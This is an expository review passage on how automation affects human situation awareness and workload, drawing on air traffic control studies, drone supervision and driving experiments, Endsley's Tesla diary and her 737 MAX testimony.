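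Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, tested the distinction more directly. Eight people directed simulated aircraft manually and with four kinds of help:

- A line swept around the radar screen and briefly showed the route, speed and destination of each aircraft it passed.
- A table listed every aircraft and marked those in conflict.
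- A decision aid also recommended how to resolve each conflict.
- An automated tower took over aircraft close to the airport.

The researchers used a version of SAGAT in which they asked participants only about the three aircraft that mattered most at that moment. This reduces the risk of penalising people for ignoring something unimportant. Participants perceived the situation significantly better with the sweeping line than under manual control or with any other kind of help. The table, which integrated the data more, gave no such benefit.

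Participants also did worse on a secondary gauge-watching task when they had the table or the decision aid. This suggests higher workload, perhaps because these displays took effort to read. Since the gauge was also visual, part of the drop may have occurred because people were looking elsewhere. Either way, automating data analysis helps only if the operator can take in the result quickly.

Comprehension was slightly better during manual periods than automated ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The comparison is hard to interpret because the automation came on when a participant's gauge score dropped, so the automated periods were also busier.

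Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) report more encouraging results in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Participants supervised an aerial and a ground vehicle on a simulated reconnaissance mission, answered radio messages and watched a map for changes. When an automated system recognised targets for them, they had higher SA and lower workload than under manual control. When the system came on only after a participant had begun to miss changes on the map, workload fell further and participants noticed more of the changes.

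The mission was demanding, so the help probably relieved people who were close to overload. The result might not hold for an operator who already had time to spare.

The effect of automation can also depend on the person. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, gave participants a software agent that planned routes for a convoy of robots. More autonomy reduced workload overall. People with low spatial ability gained SA and nearly caught up with those of high spatial ability. The latter group's task performance declined at the highest level of autonomy.

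### Two design changes compared

The reconnaissance mission can illustrate how one design change raises SA while another lowers it. A mission lasted about five minutes. Suppose that 15 targets appear and the operator takes six seconds to identify each by hand. That takes 90 seconds, or 30% of the mission. If an accurate aid labels each target and places it on the map, and the operator needs one second to check each, targets take only 15 seconds, which leaves 75 more seconds for everything else.

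Her workload falls, but she still sees every target. If she spends some of the extra time studying the map, she will be better able to say where the enemy troops are and what they are near. Both her Level 1 and Level 2 SA then improve.

In the researchers' first experiment, the ground vehicle stopped seven times per mission, and each time the operator looked at its camera picture and decided whether to continue or change the route. If a designer automated this decision, and each stop had taken the operator five seconds, she would save another 35 seconds and her workload would fall again.

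Parasuraman and colleagues measured situation awareness (SA) partly by asking whether the ground vehicle had needed rerouting. An operator who reroutes the vehicle herself knows the answer. When automation reroutes it, she knows only if she notices the vehicle turn. If she does not use the saved time to follow the vehicle, her SA falls along with her workload.

The designer could add a symbol to the map wherever the vehicle changes course, but the operator might miss it. Parasuraman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Durlach in which people detected 79% of changes to a military map, but only 37% when a distraction such as a closing window coincided with the change.

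### What drivers do with spare attention

Drivers' situation awareness in automated cars depends heavily on what they do with the attention they save. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) reviewed simulator and road studies in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload and situation awareness*. On a scale from 0 to 100, average self-reported workload was 43.5 in manual driving and 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance. It was 22.7 in highly automated driving, where the car also steers.

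Automation's effect on SA varied. Drivers who had instructions or a reason to watch the road could have better SA with automation than without it, while those who turned to other tasks had worse SA. Drivers often turned to other tasks. In highly automated cars, they completed 261% as many tasks on an in-car display as when driving manually.

The same reduction in workload can therefore accompany either a gain or a loss of SA. This supports Endsley's view that designers cannot infer SA from workload, or workload from SA. It also suggests that laboratory studies may overestimate drivers' SA if the experimenter's instructions keep them watching the road.

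A separate driving experiment by de Winter and Stanton shows how lower effort can hide a problem. Automation generally reduced the effort that drivers reported and left them more capacity for a secondary task. They reacted quickly to obvious events, such as a stop sign, a pedestrian crossing or the car ahead braking. But they often didn't react when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly. Inattention may have contributed, but so may a lack of feedback, since a slow-moving car gives its driver few signs that the automation has stopped working.

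## Evidence from cockpits, control rooms and cars

Researchers cannot freeze a real flight to ask the captain what she knows, so they study real operations mostly through radar tapes, accident reports, people's recollections and similar evidence. These sources can show that a particular combination of SA and workload occurs in real operations. They are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because hours in which nothing goes wrong rarely leave a record.

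### Errors at low and high workload

Air traffic control keeps unusually good records of its mistakes. At the time of the studies below, US controllers handling aircraft between airports had to keep them at least 5 miles apart horizontally or, below 29,000 feet, 1,000 feet apart vertically. If a controller let two aircraft get closer than that, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recorded an operational error. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, report 430 such errors in 1993, about one for every 86,000 aircraft handled.

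Endsley and Rodgers cite three earlier studies, published between 1977 and 1990, in which more errors occurred at low and moderate workload than at high workload. They caution that this may be because high workload is rare. Suppose a control centre is very busy for 100 hours out of 1,000, and 15 of its 60 errors happen in those hours. Three quarters of the errors then occur at low or moderate workload, but the error rate is three times as high in the busy hours (15 per 100 hours, compared with 5).

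The workload figures were also rough. FAA investigators estimated them after the error, on a scale from 1 to 5 that nobody had clearly defined, and most of the investigators had little or no training in what to count. The records show that controllers make errors when they are not busy, so overload cannot be the only cause, but they don't show what the controllers knew at the time.

In 1996, Debra Jones and Endsley classified 33 incidents that controllers had reported voluntarily. The most common problem was that a controller had failed to monitor available information. They attributed 53% of these failures to distraction by another task, 18% to high workload and 12% to poor vigilance. Overload and inattention, the causes behind two of Endsley's four cases, therefore both appear in real work. But high workload accounted for only about three failures and poor vigilance for about two, and controllers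 chose which incidents to report.

### Replaying real errors

To get better evidence, Endsley and Rodgers used a system that replays the recorded radar picture in sync with the recorded radio calls. Twenty working controllers in Atlanta each watched re-creations of real errors from their own part of the centre, 14 errors in all. Each replay covered the ten minutes before the error and stopped twice, two minutes before the error and at the moment it happened. At each stop, the controllers completed a version of SAGAT in which they marked on an empty map every aircraft they remembered and answered questions about each one. They also completed NASA-TLX, rating the workload they thought they would have had if they had been controlling the traffic themselves.

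On average, the controllers reported eight of about 13 aircraft. For the aircraft they reported, they gave the right altitude 60% of the time, the right heading 48% and the right speed 28%. They did better on conflicts, identifying 86% of the pairs that had lost separation or were about to. That figure may overstate their accuracy, because the scoring ignored false alarms.

They were much less likely to anticipate the error itself. In ten of the 14 replays, none of the four controllers watching had named the two aircraft involved when the replay stopped two minutes before the error. In some of these, the original controller may not yet have given the mistaken instruction, so there may have been nothing to see. But in eight replays, at least one of the four missed the error even at the moment it happened.

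Controllers' SA was worse when there was more traffic. The number of aircraft accounted for 33% of the variation in the share of aircraft that controllers reported, whereas their workload ratings accounted for only 6%. Accuracy declined with traffic on 11 of 13 measures, but with rated workload on only three. Part of the traffic effect arises because someone who can keep track of about eight aircraft will report all of them when there are eight and half of them when there are 16.

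The controllers' ability to spot conflicts, however, did not decline significantly as traffic increased, a difference that a single SA score would not show. Endsley and Rodgers think the controllers gave up less important details, such as call signs, to keep track of what mattered most.

The study also helps with a problem in the laboratory experiments, where harder tasks might have raised workload and lowered SA independently. The published statistics imply a correlation of about −0.25 between rated workload and the share of aircraft reported. Holding traffic constant reduces this to about −0.15, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Taskload predicted SA fairly well, and rated workload added little. However, the controllers rated imagined workload, and the link might have been stronger if they had actually been handling the traffic.

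Watching a replay may reduce SA. In an earlier simulation by Mogford and Tansley, trainees who were controlling traffic recalled 82% of headings, 73% of altitudes and 53% of speeds, all well above what the experienced controllers who watched replays in Atlanta recalled. Endsley and Rodgers treat this as a warning about automation that would leave controllers only monitoring. The comparison is suggestive, but the two groups saw different traffic, and the Atlanta replays were busier than a normal shift there.

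### Workload at the moment of the error

Controllers rated their workload significantly higher at the moment of the error than two minutes earlier, although the number of aircraft had not increased. Their SA scores did not change significantly. This looks like a dissociation between workload and SA.

However, the workload ratings may have risen because the controllers noticed the error. The clearest increases were in frustration and in how poorly they thought they would have performed, while mental demand and effort rose less clearly. Endsley and Rodgers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether higher workload led to the error or the error led to higher ratings. The stop at the error always came second, so order could also explain some of the increase.

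The official reports on the original errors allow another test, because for ten of the errors they give both the number of aircraft in the sector and whether the controller realised at the time that an error was happening.

| Aircraft in the sector | Controller aware of the error | Controller unaware of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 | 2 errors | 3 errors |
| 8 to 14 | 2 errors | 3 errors |

Controllers were as likely to be aware of the error in heavy traffic as in light traffic. One controller had only three aircraft but misjudged how slowly one of them was descending, turned another too late and did not realise that the two had come too close. Another controller had 12 aircraft, lost track of how slowly one was climbing and saw the error coming but could not prevent it.

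All four combinations therefore occurred in real control rooms if traffic indicates workload and awareness of the error indicates SA, though both are crude measures. Ten errors are also far too few to show that workload and SA are independent, and the table omits every case in which a controller noticed a conflict early and resolved it.

### What pilots said about older cockpits

In *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, Marilyn Adams and Richard Pew describe a pilot who remembered working hard in older cockpits but always knowing what was happening. They also report a criticism that the new glass cockpits distanced pilots psychologically from the aircraft and its surroundings. This evidence is thin, because the first comment comes from one pilot, the second comes from unnamed critics, and neither involved a measurement. Pilots in 1990 were also comparing cockpits they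 knew well with ones that were still new.

Adams and Pew offer a plausible explanation. Half a dozen screens replaced up to 400 gauges and instruments, but overseeing the automation took more discipline and thought. Adams and Pew count the effort of gaining situation awareness as part of a pilot's workload, though they distinguish that effort from the knowledge it produces. If they are right, a pilot's workload can fall simply because the pilot has stopped trying to understand the situation.

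Hard work did not guarantee awareness either. Adams and Pew describe a 1987 crash in Detroit in which air traffic control interrupted the crew before they had checked the flaps. The crew then had to deal with a runway change and confusion over which taxiway to use, and took off without lowering the flaps. Because they had received a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, they blamed it for the aircraft's poor climb and responded to the wrong problem.

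### Six months in a Tesla

Endsley studied automation in daily use by driving a Tesla Model S for six months and recording her own experience. The car's Autopilot could steer and control speed, but she still had to supervise it. She published the results in 2017 in an article whose title, as listed by SA Technologies, describes the study as "preliminary".

Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues summarise Endsley's findings in *Acclimatizing to automation*. She felt her SA was better with the automation on, because she could give less attention to controlling the car and more to traffic and road signs. Her workload was low, averaging about 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 5 in the first two months and 1.0 in the next two. She also had lapses of attention, was sometimes confused about which mode the car was in, and had unexpected changes between automated and manual control. Her trust in the system grew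 over the six months.

If her impressions were accurate, the automation gave her the combination Endsley considers ideal, high SA with low workload. But she seems to have learned more about the road while sometimes losing track of the automation, and a supervising driver needs to keep track of both. Her workload also fell with practice, so the drop does not show how much less work the automation was than driving by hand.

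The study's only driver was its author, an expert on how automation goes wrong. She probably watched the system more carefully than most owners would. She also judged her own SA, and a driver cannot report a hazard she never noticed. But she had spent years warning that automation reduces SA, so she is unlikely to have reported an improvement because she expected one.

Other drivers have also found the work light. Heikoop and colleagues had nine employees of a car company use Autopilot on British motorways for about an hour each. Their average NASA-TLX workload was 19% of the maximum, and it fell as they got used to the car. In one of their two drives, they had to press a button at every bridge, and they did so at 88% of them. This shows they were looking at the road, but not that they would have noticed an automation error. Another study Heikoop and colleagues cite suggests that workload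 depends heavily on the driver and the road. Workload was 10% for experienced Tesla drivers on a quiet highway and 43% for newcomers on a busy city ring road.

### The 737 MAX crashes

Endsley made her most prominent public statement on automation after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. In her written testimony to the US House of Representatives, *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, Endsley (2019) pointed out that the flight manuals had not mentioned MCAS and that no display showed when it was acting.

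The pilots in the crashes had too little information to understand what was happening, but they were also overloaded, so the crashes were not examples of low workload leading to poor awareness. While dealing with several alerts, the pilots had to pull on the controls with a force that the Lion Air investigation put at more than 100 pounds. John Cox, an accident investigator, described about seven simultaneous failures and called the situation "pandemonium" in the hearing published in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

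In the second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, automation may have reduced the pilots' awareness as well as their work. The crew had set a speed of 238 knots, but the automatic throttle left the engines near full power and the aircraft reached about 340 knots, which made it much harder to adjust the pitch by hand. Endsley thought the pilots had probably lost track of their speed because they relied on the throttle system. She inferred this from a preliminary accident report and allowed that the pilots might instead have failed to see why speed mattered. Cox knew of informal simulator tests in which European and North American pilots had let the speed get too high, so the situation itself may have made speed easy to overlook.

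Endsley said in the testimony that automation can add work at busy moments and make quiet periods even less engaging. Average workload can then fall while the peaks get worse. Suppose automation lowers a pilot's workload from 30 to 20 out of 100 during 50 quiet minutes but raises it from 70 to 85 during ten busy ones. The average falls from about 37 to 31, so a questionnaire after the flight might suggest an improvement even though the pilot was less engaged when it was quiet and closer to overload when it was busy.

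Some of the testimony rested on direct evidence. For example, when researchers re-created one automation-related accident, 10 of 12 pilots made the same error as the original crew. Endsley also repeated her "automation conundrum". A note in the hearing record credits the wording to "From here to autonomy", her 2017 review of research on people and automation. The conundrum generalises from that research and does not predict how much awareness people would lose with a given improvement in reliability.

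Endsley told Congress that low SA would hamper people even more as automation became more capable. She was extrapolating to systems that nobody had yet tested. In her Tesla diary, she reported better SA with the automation on, which does not quite fit this prediction, but Autopilot still made enough mistakes to give her a reason to keep watching.
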